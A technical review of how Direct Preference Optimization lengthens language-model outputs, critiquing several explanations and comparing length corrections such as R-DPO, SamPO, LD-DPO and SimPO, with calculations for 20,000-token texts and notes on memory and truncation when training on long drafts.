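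Their comparison with formatting suggests that the strength of a bias is not the only factor in how much DPO amplifies it. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, with each winning roughly 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens but raised its rate of Markdown use only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs. For the larger model, the rate barely moved. In another experiment, they planted a bias towards certain first names in the signatures of responses. Responses signed with a name from one favoured group won about two-thirds of the comparisons in which only the name differed, a bias similar in strength to the one towards Markdown, but DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with such a name from 52% to 99%.

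### Extrapolation beyond the training data

Park and colleagues propose instead that the learned reward is reliable on texts like those in the dataset but favours length on the longer texts that the policy writes. They tested this with the models trained at a beta of 0.1, including those with a length penalty. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the policies wrote.

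This is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of the correlation follows from the definition of implicit reward. On text that a policy writes itself, the expected log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence there, which cannot be negative. The sum therefore tends to rise with every token, whether or not the policy has learned to prefer length. If the divergence averages $d$ nats per token and is small, the log-ratio's variance is about $2d$ per token. For answers with mean length $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s$, and with independent tokens, the share of variance that length explains is about

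$$R^2\approx\frac{d\,s^2}{d\,s^2+2\bar T}$$

Ferrara and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.018 nats per token for their 8-billion-parameter DPO model. If we assume, for illustration, a mean length of 160 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, that divergence gives a share of 36%, which is within the range that Park and colleagues report.

*LaSeR* (2025) reports on 32 attempts at one competition mathematics problem by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The summed log-ratio against the base model rose with length in every case. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than correct ones, so a high total was not a sign of quality. The same problem arises when developers use a DPO model's implicit reward to rank its own answers and build new pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the winners of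 such a ranking were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Another round of DPO on these pairs would teach the model to write even longer answers.

However, the definition of implicit reward does not fully explain the link between implicit reward and length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The link was strongest in the smallest model. It was also stronger in models that stayed closer to the reference model, which is the opposite of what the formula above predicts. Weaker models, and those under a tighter constraint, may rely more on simple features such as length.

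The lengths of the answers are better evidence of extrapolation than the correlation is. Park and colleagues' models wrote answers far longer than typical responses in the data, just as Geng and colleagues' model went from a preference for three headings over two to writing 81. Extrapolation therefore extends label bias, because the labels supply a small preference for length and the policy applies it beyond the lengths that anyone judged.

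Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, for rewards in general, checking the training pairs alone cannot rule out length exploitation. How strongly a reward appears to depend on length varies with the texts used to measure it, so a developer also has to check the trained policy's own outputs.

### Length in the loss itself

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO would favour length even without biased labels, because the margin compares two sums over different numbers of tokens. They say a longer chosen response gets an overestimated reward and contributes more to the gradient, while a shorter one gets an underestimated reward and contributes less. *Limite 1B* gives the first part of this argument as its reason for averaging over tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) summarises the concern as longer responses receiving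 more gradient updates.

A longer response adds more terms to the gradient whether it is chosen or rejected. The update makes the policy less likely to stop where the shorter response ended if the longer one was chosen, and more likely to stop there if the shorter one was chosen. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, and swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses its update. If longer responses are chosen and rejected equally often in otherwise comparable pairs, the effects on length cancel on average. The loss can create a preference for length only later, when the pairs' weights begin to differ.

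Those weights also count against Lu and colleagues' account. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs with overestimated rewards influence training less than pairs with underestimated rewards.

Lu and colleagues tested their explanation on two subsets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset, first with DPO and then separately with their own method, SamPO, which samples the same number of tokens from each response. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following and knowledge. The starting model scored 49.7.

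| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen response was always shorter, DPO training collapsed, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, fell from 37.2 before training to 6.0. But length perfectly predicts the label in each subset, so a model could also have fitted the subset with shorter chosen responses by learning only to write very little. The two subsets also contain different prompts and probably different kinds of errors. Lu and colleagues report rewards and benchmark scores for this experiment but not output lengths, so it doesn't show that the loss lengthens answers.

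The comparison with SamPO is more informative because the texts and labels are the same. Equalising the number of tokens prevented the collapse, so the unequal sums probably contributed to it. When the rejected responses are longer, DPO pushes down more tokens than it pushes up, which could damage the model's general ability. That would be an effect of the loss, but not a preference for long answers. When Ferrara and colleagues tried SamPO on MultiPref, it produced longer answers than plain DPO, with 421 tokens versus 385 for the small model and 383 versus 378 for the large one. Unequal token counts therefore cannot have been the main cause of lengthening there.

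### LD-DPO's argument about gradients

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for length sensitivity as the basis for their method, LD-DPO. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

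Each token lowers a text's probability, so the DPO loss usually has a larger derivative with respect to the probability of the longer response. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly raises the probability of the chosen response when it is longer. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers that response's probability, which does not necessarily make the chosen one more likely. They attribute the verbosity of DPO-trained models to this asymmetry.

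The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Training changes the model's parameters, and the probabilities change only as a result. By the chain rule, each derivative has to be multiplied by the gradient of the corresponding probability with respect to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The probability in this expression cancels the one in the denominator. This leaves $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ for the chosen response and the same expression with the opposite sign for the rejected one. Both log-probabilities have the same weight, whatever the lengths of the responses.

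Suppose a model gives each token a probability of one half, and the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. The ratio of Liu and colleagues' two derivatives is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If this ratio governed training, the rejected response would have no detectable effect. The ratio is so large only because the derivatives are taken with respect to probability, and a fixed change in probability is proportionally much greater for a less likely text.

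The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size, contrary to Raheja and Pochhi's claim that the loss responds more strongly to the rejected response's log-probability. Likelihood displacement does occur, but it arises from the overlap and relative size of the two responses' gradients with respect to the parameters.

Liu and colleagues also found that, during training, the policy usually gave the chosen response a lower log-probability than the rejected one when the chosen response was longer, and a higher one when the rejected response was longer. But this would be true of almost any language model, including the reference model before DPO, because longer texts have lower probabilities. The DPO margin subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so this pattern doesn't show that the margin depends on length.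 LD-DPO may still shorten answers, but this argument doesn't explain why.

### Why sources disagree on the direction of the bias

Lu and colleagues expect a longer response to receive too high a reward, while Liu and colleagues write that the extra part of a longer response directly lowers the reward. Both can be right, depending on the average log-ratio per token. For a response of $T$ tokens with average log-ratio $\bar\ell$, the implicit reward is

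$$\hat r=\beta\,T\,\bar\ell$$

If two responses have the same average $\bar\ell$, the longer one has the higher reward when $\bar\ell$ is positive and the lower reward when it is negative. When $\bar\ell$ is zero, length has no effect on the reward.

The sign of the average log-ratio depends largely on where the text came from. It is normally positive on a policy's own outputs, which explains the results in *LaSeR* and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. It is negative on average on texts from the reference model once the two models differ. In a training dataset it can have either sign, and likelihood displacement pushes it down. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO's reward differences on test pairs stayed close to 0.1 regardless of the difference in length. This fits an average log-ratio near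 zero on those texts and agrees with the weak correlation that Park and colleagues found on their dataset.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the log-ratio with the log-probability. Lengthening a text always lowers its log-probability but can raise or lower its log-ratio.

When the average log-ratio per token is negative, longer responses get a lower implicit reward, but pairs in which the longer response was preferred get more weight in training. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token in both has a log-ratio of −0.01. With beta at 0.1, the margin is −0.2 and the pair's weight is 0.55. If the shorter response had been chosen instead, the margin would be +0.2 and the weight 0.45. This difference could lengthen the policy's outputs even if the labels were unbiased. With a positive average, the weights swap, so training would favour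 shorter outputs. This mechanism is an inference from the loss rather than an experimental finding, but it is a reason to track the average log-ratio during training.

### Prompts that name a length

Average outputs in all these studies were under 700 tokens, and the prompts mostly didn't specify a length. It's unclear whether the absolute or the percentage increase would carry over to a request for 10,000 words. DPO lengthened the outputs of Ferrara and colleagues' smaller model by 96 tokens, or 33%. In a 10,000-word answer, an extra 96 tokens would be negligible, but an extra 33% would be 3,300 words.

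A requested length also changes what a good judge rewards. Many models write much less than the prompt asks for, so the longer draft should often win, and adding length helps until the model reaches the target. But if nearly every draft falls short, the pairs contain no example of a text that lost because it was too long. The policy could learn that longer is better without learning where to stop, and then overshoot. A safer dataset would include drafts on both sides of the target and prompts that ask for different lengths, so that always preferring the longer draft would often pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method, LIFT-DPO, that also counters length bias by changing the prompts in the training data.

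Label bias could have a much larger effect on long drafts because their lengths vary so much. Two LongWriter-8B drafts of the 20,000-word VOLTBench story differ by about 4,300 tokens on average. If the longer draft were chosen 60% of the time, chosen drafts would average 860 tokens more than rejected ones. With beta at 0.1, the earlier formula gives a rise of 8,600 tokens, which would roughly double the model's average length. That would still be an improvement for this model, whose drafts average only about a third of the requested length, but it would be a serious fault in a model that already writes to the requested length.

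A model with consistent answer lengths grows much less, because for a given bias per token the rise is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of length. If the lengths varied a tenth as much, the rise would be only 86 tokens. A lower beta makes the rise larger. At a beta of 0.0015, which would restore the per-token change of a short answer, the formula predicts a rise of more than 570,000 tokens. No real training run would get near that optimum, but the lower beta still removes most of the restraint on a length bias.

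The weighting effect also becomes extreme at this scale. With an average log-ratio of −0.01 per token and a beta of 0.1, a difference of 4,300 tokens shifts the margin by 4.3. Pairs that the longer draft won would have a weight of 0.99, and pairs that the shorter draft won would have a weight of 0.01. The model would learn almost entirely from pairs that the longer draft won, even if the labels were accurate and the shorter drafts had won half the time.

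## Length corrections and what they do at 20,000 tokens

Several teams have changed the DPO loss to reduce the influence of length on training. They tested most of these corrections on answers of a few hundred tokens, so the effect on much longer texts mostly has to be calculated. A single pair can show most of this effect, with a chosen text of 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) and a rejected text of 14,000 tokens (about 10,500 words).

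Plain DPO gives this pair a weight that depends on the average log-ratio, as it does for any pair of unequal length. If every token has a log-ratio of −0.01 and beta is 0.1, the weight is 0.002 with the shorter text chosen, and it would be 0.998 if the judge had chosen the longer one. A good correction should bring these two weights closer together.

### A price on every token

The earliest correction, R-DPO, comes from Park and colleagues. They subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

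$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a text. The new term is a fixed number for each pair, so it has no gradient of its own. It acts only through the pair's weight, which rises when the shorter text won and falls when the longer one did.

On the Anthropic dialogues, with $\alpha$ at 0.005 or 0.01, the penalty shortened answers considerably and raised win rates slightly. On the Reddit summaries, with much larger values of $\alpha$, it lowered win rates slightly. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant. The benefit is clearer at equal length. Penalised models trained with a low beta wrote answers as short as those of plain DPO with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries.

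These values of $\alpha$ suit short texts. Lengths in the dialogue data have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so an $\alpha$ of 0.01 turns a typical difference into a moderate shift of 0.7. For the 8,000-token and 14,000-token texts, the shift is −60, and the pair keeps a weight of almost 1 until its margin approaches 60, even if the judge's preference was slight or doubtful. If the longer text is preferred instead, the shift is +60 and the weight is about $10^{-26}$. A preference for the longer draft would then have practically no effect on training, even if the judge chose it because the shorter one broke off halfway.

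To reach a margin of 60 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy needs a gap of 600 nats, or 0.027 nats per token across the pair's 22,000 tokens. That is close to the 0.033 nats per token at which a pair of 300-token answers reaches a margin of 2. R-DPO would therefore prevent early saturation only in pairs where the shorter text was preferred, and the policy would mostly learn to write shorter texts. An $\alpha$ of about 0.00012 would keep the shift for this pair at 0.7.

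### Dropping or discounting part of the longer text

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, draws a random sample from the longer text, as large as the shorter text, and ignores the rest:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell_t(y_l),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=n=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

Here $\ell_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. In the example, SamPO uses all 8,000 tokens of the chosen text and samples 8,000 of the rejected text's 14,000, so each token in the rejected text has a 57% chance of being included. On average, the sample would include about 17 tokens of a 30-token contradiction, but it would miss a single decisive word 43% of the time.

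On average over the random draws, the SamPO margin equals

$$\beta\,n\,\big(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l\big)$$

where $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the average log-ratios per token. SamPO is thus length-normalised DPO multiplied by the length of the shorter text, plus sampling noise. It removes the effect of unequal lengths but leaves early saturation in place: with beta at 0.1, this pair reaches a margin of 2 when the averages differ by only 0.0025 nats. The noise also grows with length. If the log-ratios of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling alone gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.06 for texts of 80 and 140 tokens.

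Length corrections give mostly good results on short answers. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 23.2% to 32.0% and shortened answers from 422 tokens to 375. With Pythia 2.8B, it shortened dialogue replies from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70. Its win rate was higher than DPO's on both tasks.

Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators mark a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as acceptable or incorrect. On role-play dialogue, the closest of their tasks to fiction, the annotators marked 59.1% of answers acceptable before preference training, 57.4% after DPO and 63.6% after SamPO.

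LD-DPO keeps the longer text's tokens in order and discounts those beyond the length of the shorter text. Liu and colleagues raise the probability of each excess token to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which has no connection with R-DPO's $\alpha$. Applied to both the policy and the reference model, the discount gives an implicit reward of

$$\hat r_{\text{LD}}(y)=\beta\left[\sum_{t\le n}\ell_t(y)+\alpha\sum_{t>n}\ell_t(y)\right]$$

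An $\alpha$ of 1 is plain DPO. With an $\alpha$ of 0, the last 6,000 tokens of the rejected text drop out of the loss. This could seriously mislead training if, for example, the draft was good for 8,000 tokens and then fell into a loop. The judge rejected it for the loop, but LD-DPO would lower the probability of the good part and not penalise the loop. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the last 6,000 tokens would count as much as 3,000 ordinary tokens.

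Even on short answers, giving the tail some weight worked better than ignoring it. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and slightly lower for the corresponding base models after SFT. Most of the shortening occurred as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra text carries information about quality as well as a preference for length.

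Discounting only the chosen or only the rejected texts also shortens answers, but less than discounting both. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama3-8B-Instruct trained with plain DPO gave answers of 393 tokens. Discounting only chosen texts reduced this to 352, discounting only rejected texts to 351, and discounting both to 308. The weighting effect could explain why discounting either side shortens answers. When the average log-ratio is negative, discounting the tail moves a pair's weight back towards one half, which favours shorter outputs whichever text won.

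Liu and colleagues compared most of these methods on six models. The table gives the averages over all six on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.7 | 285 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 337 |
| R-DPO | 22.5 | 278 |
| SamPO | 23.0 | 316 |
| SimPO | 21.7 | 316 |
| LD-DPO | 25.4 | 270 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on every model, but the comparison favours it because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its $\alpha$ and picked the best for each model, while R-DPO and SimPO each had one setting throughout. On all six models, LD-DPO also made answers shorter than they were before preference training, so it did more than undo DPO's lengthening. Shorter answers may be welcome in a chat model, but many long-form models already write far less than users request.

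### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO divides each text's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$m_{\text{LN}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\ell_\theta(y_l)=\beta\,\big(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l\big)$$

This loss gives the tokens of each text the same total weight, regardless of length. In the example pair, each chosen token counts 1.75 times as much as each rejected one, because the same total is divided among more tokens in the rejected text.

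Averaging also changes how large a gap a given margin requires. With the beta of 5 in *Limite 1B*, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 0.4 nats per token, for example a rise of 0.2 across the chosen text and a fall of 0.2 across the rejected one. A rise of 0.2 nats takes a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.24, a noticeable change in how the model writes. For two 20,000-token texts, the total gap is 8,000 nats, compared with 20 nats under the summed loss with beta at 0.1. Averaging therefore restores the per-token signal but restrains the text as a whole much less. If the data contain a harmful regularity, such as a preference for one opening phrase, the policy can move 400 times as far towards it before the pair loses its influence.

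Averaging also changes the balance within a mixed batch. Before averaging, the gradient of a 20,000-token pair is 8 to 67 times as large as that of a 300-token pair. Averaging reduces this ratio to between one eighth and one. Long pairs no longer dominate the short ones, but noise within a long pair may now make its contribution rather small.

Averaging does not guarantee that the policy will be indifferent to length. If training fitted the preferences perfectly, each text's average log-ratio times beta would equal its reward minus some constant $c(x)$ for the prompt. Multiplying by the length gives the policy:

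$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent contains the length. If two texts of 8,000 and 14,000 tokens each have a reward 0.1 above $c(x)$ and beta is 5, the probability of the shorter text grows by a factor of $e^{160}$ and that of the longer one by $e^{280}$. Plain DPO at its optimum would multiply both by the same factor. Poor long texts lose more probability than poor short ones, but a well-trained policy writes mostly texts with above-average rewards, and among those the longer ones gain more at equal reward. Real training stops far short of these values, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect.

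The closest available experiment did produce longer outputs. *Limite 1B* trained a small mathematics model for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The chosen texts were solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected texts were solutions by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Every pair fitted into a context of 65,536 tokens, so no text was truncated. This stage increased average solution length on all seven benchmarks, by 19% to 59%. The largest increase was from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000.

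Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four when solutions could run to 61,440 tokens. This limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because the gain on AIME 2025, a competition benchmark, was 3.4 points with that limit and 7.7 with a limit about twice as high. No comparison run used the summed loss, so the lengthening could also come from the data. The texts are also mathematical reasoning rather than prose, and extra checking can help in such reasoning.

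### Averaging without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average the policy's plain log-probabilities and also require the chosen text to win by at least a target $\gamma$:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma$$

The SimPO experiments used $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6, and training sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. In tests on four models, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. SimPO did not always shorten answers, and in some settings they were up to 26% longer than DPO's.

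Averaging the log-probabilities is essential here. Without it, one Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its outputs became long and repetitive. For a pair whose lengths differ as much as those in the example, averaging also removes most of the large initial margin that summing would create.

Other teams have had less success with SimPO. Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues, and the average reply shrank to 15 tokens. The model answered "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred reply was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's replies to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a model can have a high win rate even when its replies are obviously too short.

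SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured only modest drift, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models, but they warn that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. With a beta of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1, a margin of 2 after subtracting $\gamma$ requires the preferred text's average log-probability to exceed the rejected text's by 1.2 nats per token. If both texts are 20,000 tokens long, the total difference is 24,000 nats.

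### Margins for strength and uncertainty

The newest correction, from September 2026, keeps the reference model and adds two kinds of information. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use datasets in which annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a response, on a scale of $k=1$ to 3. The length-normalised version of their method uses

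$$m_{\text{UNM}}=\frac{1}{q(x)}\left[\beta\,\big(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l\big)-\tau k\right]$$

where $\tau$ is 1. A strong preference thus requires a larger difference between the two texts than a weak one. The scale $q(x)$, between 0.5 and 2, depends on the prompt. A high value makes the loss less sensitive, which is meant to help when preferences on a prompt are uncertain.

To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and record how well each separates the held-out pairs. They then train a small network to predict $q(x)$ from the prompt. They prove that, without length normalisation, this step can treat variation in length as uncertainty, so that if two prompts have otherwise identical preferences, the one with more variable response lengths gets the higher scale. Drafts of long texts vary so much in length that the summed version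 would probably be a poor choice for them.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model scored the resulting answers higher than those of a plain DPO model on 65.3% of 800 prompts, and the answers were about 4% shorter. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The five auxiliary models add considerably to the cost of training.

The example pair would have had no influence on these results, because training gave zero weight to any pair in which the prompt and a response together exceeded 4,096 tokens. The evaluation also capped answers at 512 tokens.

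For long texts, the choice of beta is more instructive than the win rates. Khorasani and colleagues multiply a summed beta of 0.05 by the median response length, 364.5 tokens, to get 18.2. At a median of 20,000 tokens, the same rule would give 1,000. Leaving the strength margin aside, a margin of 2 would then require only 0.002 nats per token, or 40 nats in total, the same as under the summed loss. Keeping beta at 18.2 would require 0.11 nats per token, or about 2,200 in total. Averaging makes texts of unequal length comparable at any beta, but it strengthens the per-token signal only if beta does not grow with length.

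The next table applies all the corrections to the example pair, again with a log-ratio of −0.01 for every token. For SimPO, it assumes equal average log-probabilities. The last column gives the gap at which two 20,000-token texts reach a margin of 2.

| Loss | Weight if the 8,000-token text won | Weight if the 14,000-token text won | Gap for a margin of 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 20 |
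| R-DPO, alpha 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 20 |
| SamPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 |
| LD-DPO, alpha 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| LD-DPO, alpha 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Length-normalised DPO, beta 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8,000 |
| SimPO, beta 2.5, gamma 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 24,000 |
| Normalised margins, beta 18.2, k = 1, q = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 3,300 |

R-DPO reverses the imbalance instead of removing it, and LD-DPO at its usual setting removes only part of it. When both texts have the same length, R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO are identical to plain DPO, so they don't reduce early saturation.

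### Conflicting evidence on averaging

Tülu 3 compared several preference methods and found that only length-normalised DPO improved on its starting checkpoint. This result is the best-known argument for averaging, and later open models have used the method.

Other comparisons are less favourable. Lu and colleagues tested a version of DPO that averages the log-ratios and then multiplies them by the mean length of the pair. With Tulu2-13B-SFT, it cut answers from DPO's 372 tokens to 283, but its length-controlled win rate was 14.5%, against 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. They take this as evidence that sampling works better than averaging because it preserves the variation among tokens. But the average margins of the two methods differ only by a factor for length, so the difference in win rate may come from that factor or from the noise that sampling adds.

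Khorasani and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the effect of averaging. One baseline uses the strength margins with summed log-ratios, and one control uses the same margins with averaged log-ratios and a constant scale. Against the plain DPO model, the summed version won 58.1% of comparisons on a panel of 400 prompts and 54.8% on the panel of 800. The averaged version won 62.0% and 56.6%. The gain is small, and on the larger panel it is well within measurement uncertainty. Most of the full method's advantage there came from the learned scale.

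One reason for the mixed results may be that the reference model already corrects some of the length bias. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data, and found 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging. They suggest that dividing by the reference model's probability partly offsets the bias, since both models give longer texts lower probabilities. Averaging would then have less to correct in DPO than in a method without a reference model.

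None of these comparisons retuned beta at several text lengths. On short answers, a developer can choose beta to give either loss much the same scale. At 20,000 tokens, the usual settings of the two losses differ by a factor of 400, so a comparison at those settings would mostly reflect the difference in beta.

### Removing a bias and obeying a request

A model without any length bias can still ignore a request for 10,000 words. The corrections reduce the influence of length on every pair, regardless of the length requested, but to follow such requests a model has to learn when to write more and when to write less.

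LIFT-DPO suggests that stating a length in the prompt could help. In the example pair, if the prompt asks for 6,000 words, the 8,000-token text fits and the 14,000-token text is too long. If it asks for 10,500 words, the labels are reversed. When the dataset contains both versions, each text is preferred once and rejected once, so the label can be predicted only from the match between the request and the text, not from length or quality. Both texts in a pair still answer the same prompt, so the DPO derivation holds.

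Some corrections would interfere with this lesson. R-DPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would give full weight to the request for the shorter text and none to the request for the longer one. Given the longer request, LD-DPO with an $\alpha$ of 0 would teach the policy not to stop after 8,000 tokens, where the rejected text ended. It would teach nothing about stopping after 14,000, because the loss ignores the end of the chosen text. SamPO would include the chosen text's end-of-text marker in 57% of draws.

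Length-normalised DPO always includes the marker, but as one token among 14,000. In every version of the loss, the decision to stop depends heavily on this token, and the policy has to link it to a number stated thousands of tokens earlier. This is another reason to vary the requested lengths in the training prompts. A developer could apply a length correction to pairs whose prompts leave the length open, and use the uncorrected loss, with a suitable beta, for pairs whose prompts specify a length.

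## Training on whole long texts: methods and results

To apply any of these losses to 10,000-word drafts, a developer first has to train on both full texts of each pair. Many DPO recipes cut texts off long before that length, but the LongWriter project built preference pairs from long drafts. Its model improved on average in both length and quality, though the gains were uneven.

### Memory for a pair of long texts

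Some of the memory used in training, such as the space for the model's weights, doesn't depend on text length, but the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient take up more memory with every token. To save memory, developers often store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest, a technique called gradient checkpointing. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token in each layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, these inputs take 6.8 gigabytes for a pair of 13,000-token texts, at two bytes per number. The model's raw scores for the whole vocabulary at every position take another 6.7 gigabytes. For a pair of 300-token answers, the inputs and scores together take about 0.3 gigabytes.

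DPO needs only the log-probability of each token in the text, so a program can reduce peak memory by computing the vocabulary scores in slices and discarding each slice after use. The two texts don't have to be in memory together, because only the weight $\sigma(-m)$ links them in the gradient. A program can run both through the model without storing activations, compute the margin $m$, and then process each text separately with the weight fixed. This requires one extra forward pass per text. If a single text is still too long for one processor, several can each take a consecutive part of it. They have to exchange data, because every prediction depends on the earlier tokens, but the log-ratio of the text is the sum of the parts' log-ratios.

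Programs often pad the shorter texts in a batch to match the length of the longest, which can waste more memory than the long texts use. In a batch with 31 pairs of 300-token texts and one pair of 20,000-token texts, about 95% of the positions would be padding. Packing avoids this by laying texts end to end in one sequence and preventing each from attending to the others. For DPO, the program also has to record which tokens belong to which response.

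In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on packed sequences of 32,000 tokens. They used one machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and moved some data to CPU memory. A DPO pair of 10,000-word texts, at about 13,000 tokens each, is shorter than one of these sequences, so DPO on such texts should be feasible on similar hardware if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance.

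### What truncation removes

Short sequence limits are still common. The SimPO and TGDPO experiments capped sequences at 2,048 tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) used a limit of 1,024 tokens by default and 2,048 for the preference data of OLMo 2, an open model.

Cutting a 10,000-word text at 2,048 tokens leaves roughly the first 1,500 words. The label still reflects the judge's view of the whole text, but the gradient is computed only on the opening. If a judge rejected a novel because its plot became incoherent in chapter eight, DPO would lower the probability of a good first chapter.

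If one isolated flaw decides each pair and is equally likely to occur anywhere in the text, only about 15% of the labels concern something within the truncation limit. Truncation also removes the noise from the later text, but by the earlier noise calculation, a developer would still need about 6.5 times as many pairs for the same precision. More pairs would not help with faults that occur only near the end, such as an unresolved plot or a conclusion that contradicts the argument.

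Truncation also removes the end-of-text marker from any draft that exceeds the length limit. If both drafts exceed it, the pair contains no information about when to stop. If only the chosen draft exceeds it, the rejected draft keeps its marker. Training then makes the policy less likely to stop where the rejected draft ended, but doesn't teach it where the chosen draft ended. In a dataset where longer drafts usually win, many pairs would have this form, and the policy could learn to keep writing without learning when to stop.

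Developers can instead discard pairs that exceed the limit, or give them zero weight as Khorasani and colleagues did. This avoids the distortions, but the policy then learns nothing from long texts.

### Supervised examples and the limit on output length

DPO also needs a starting model that can write at the required length. Bai and colleagues asked eight leading models of 2024 for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and average output levelled off at around 2,000 words. It fell for requests above 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

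To find the cause, they trained GLM-4-9B, an open model, on three subsets of the same 180,000 chat examples, limited to outputs of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only 1.9% of the original set but doubled the maximum output length. The base model had seen much longer documents in pretraining, so the limit came from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

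Preventing the chat version of GLM-4-9B from choosing the end-of-text marker did not help. The model repeated its answer over and over, or repeated single words and emojis.

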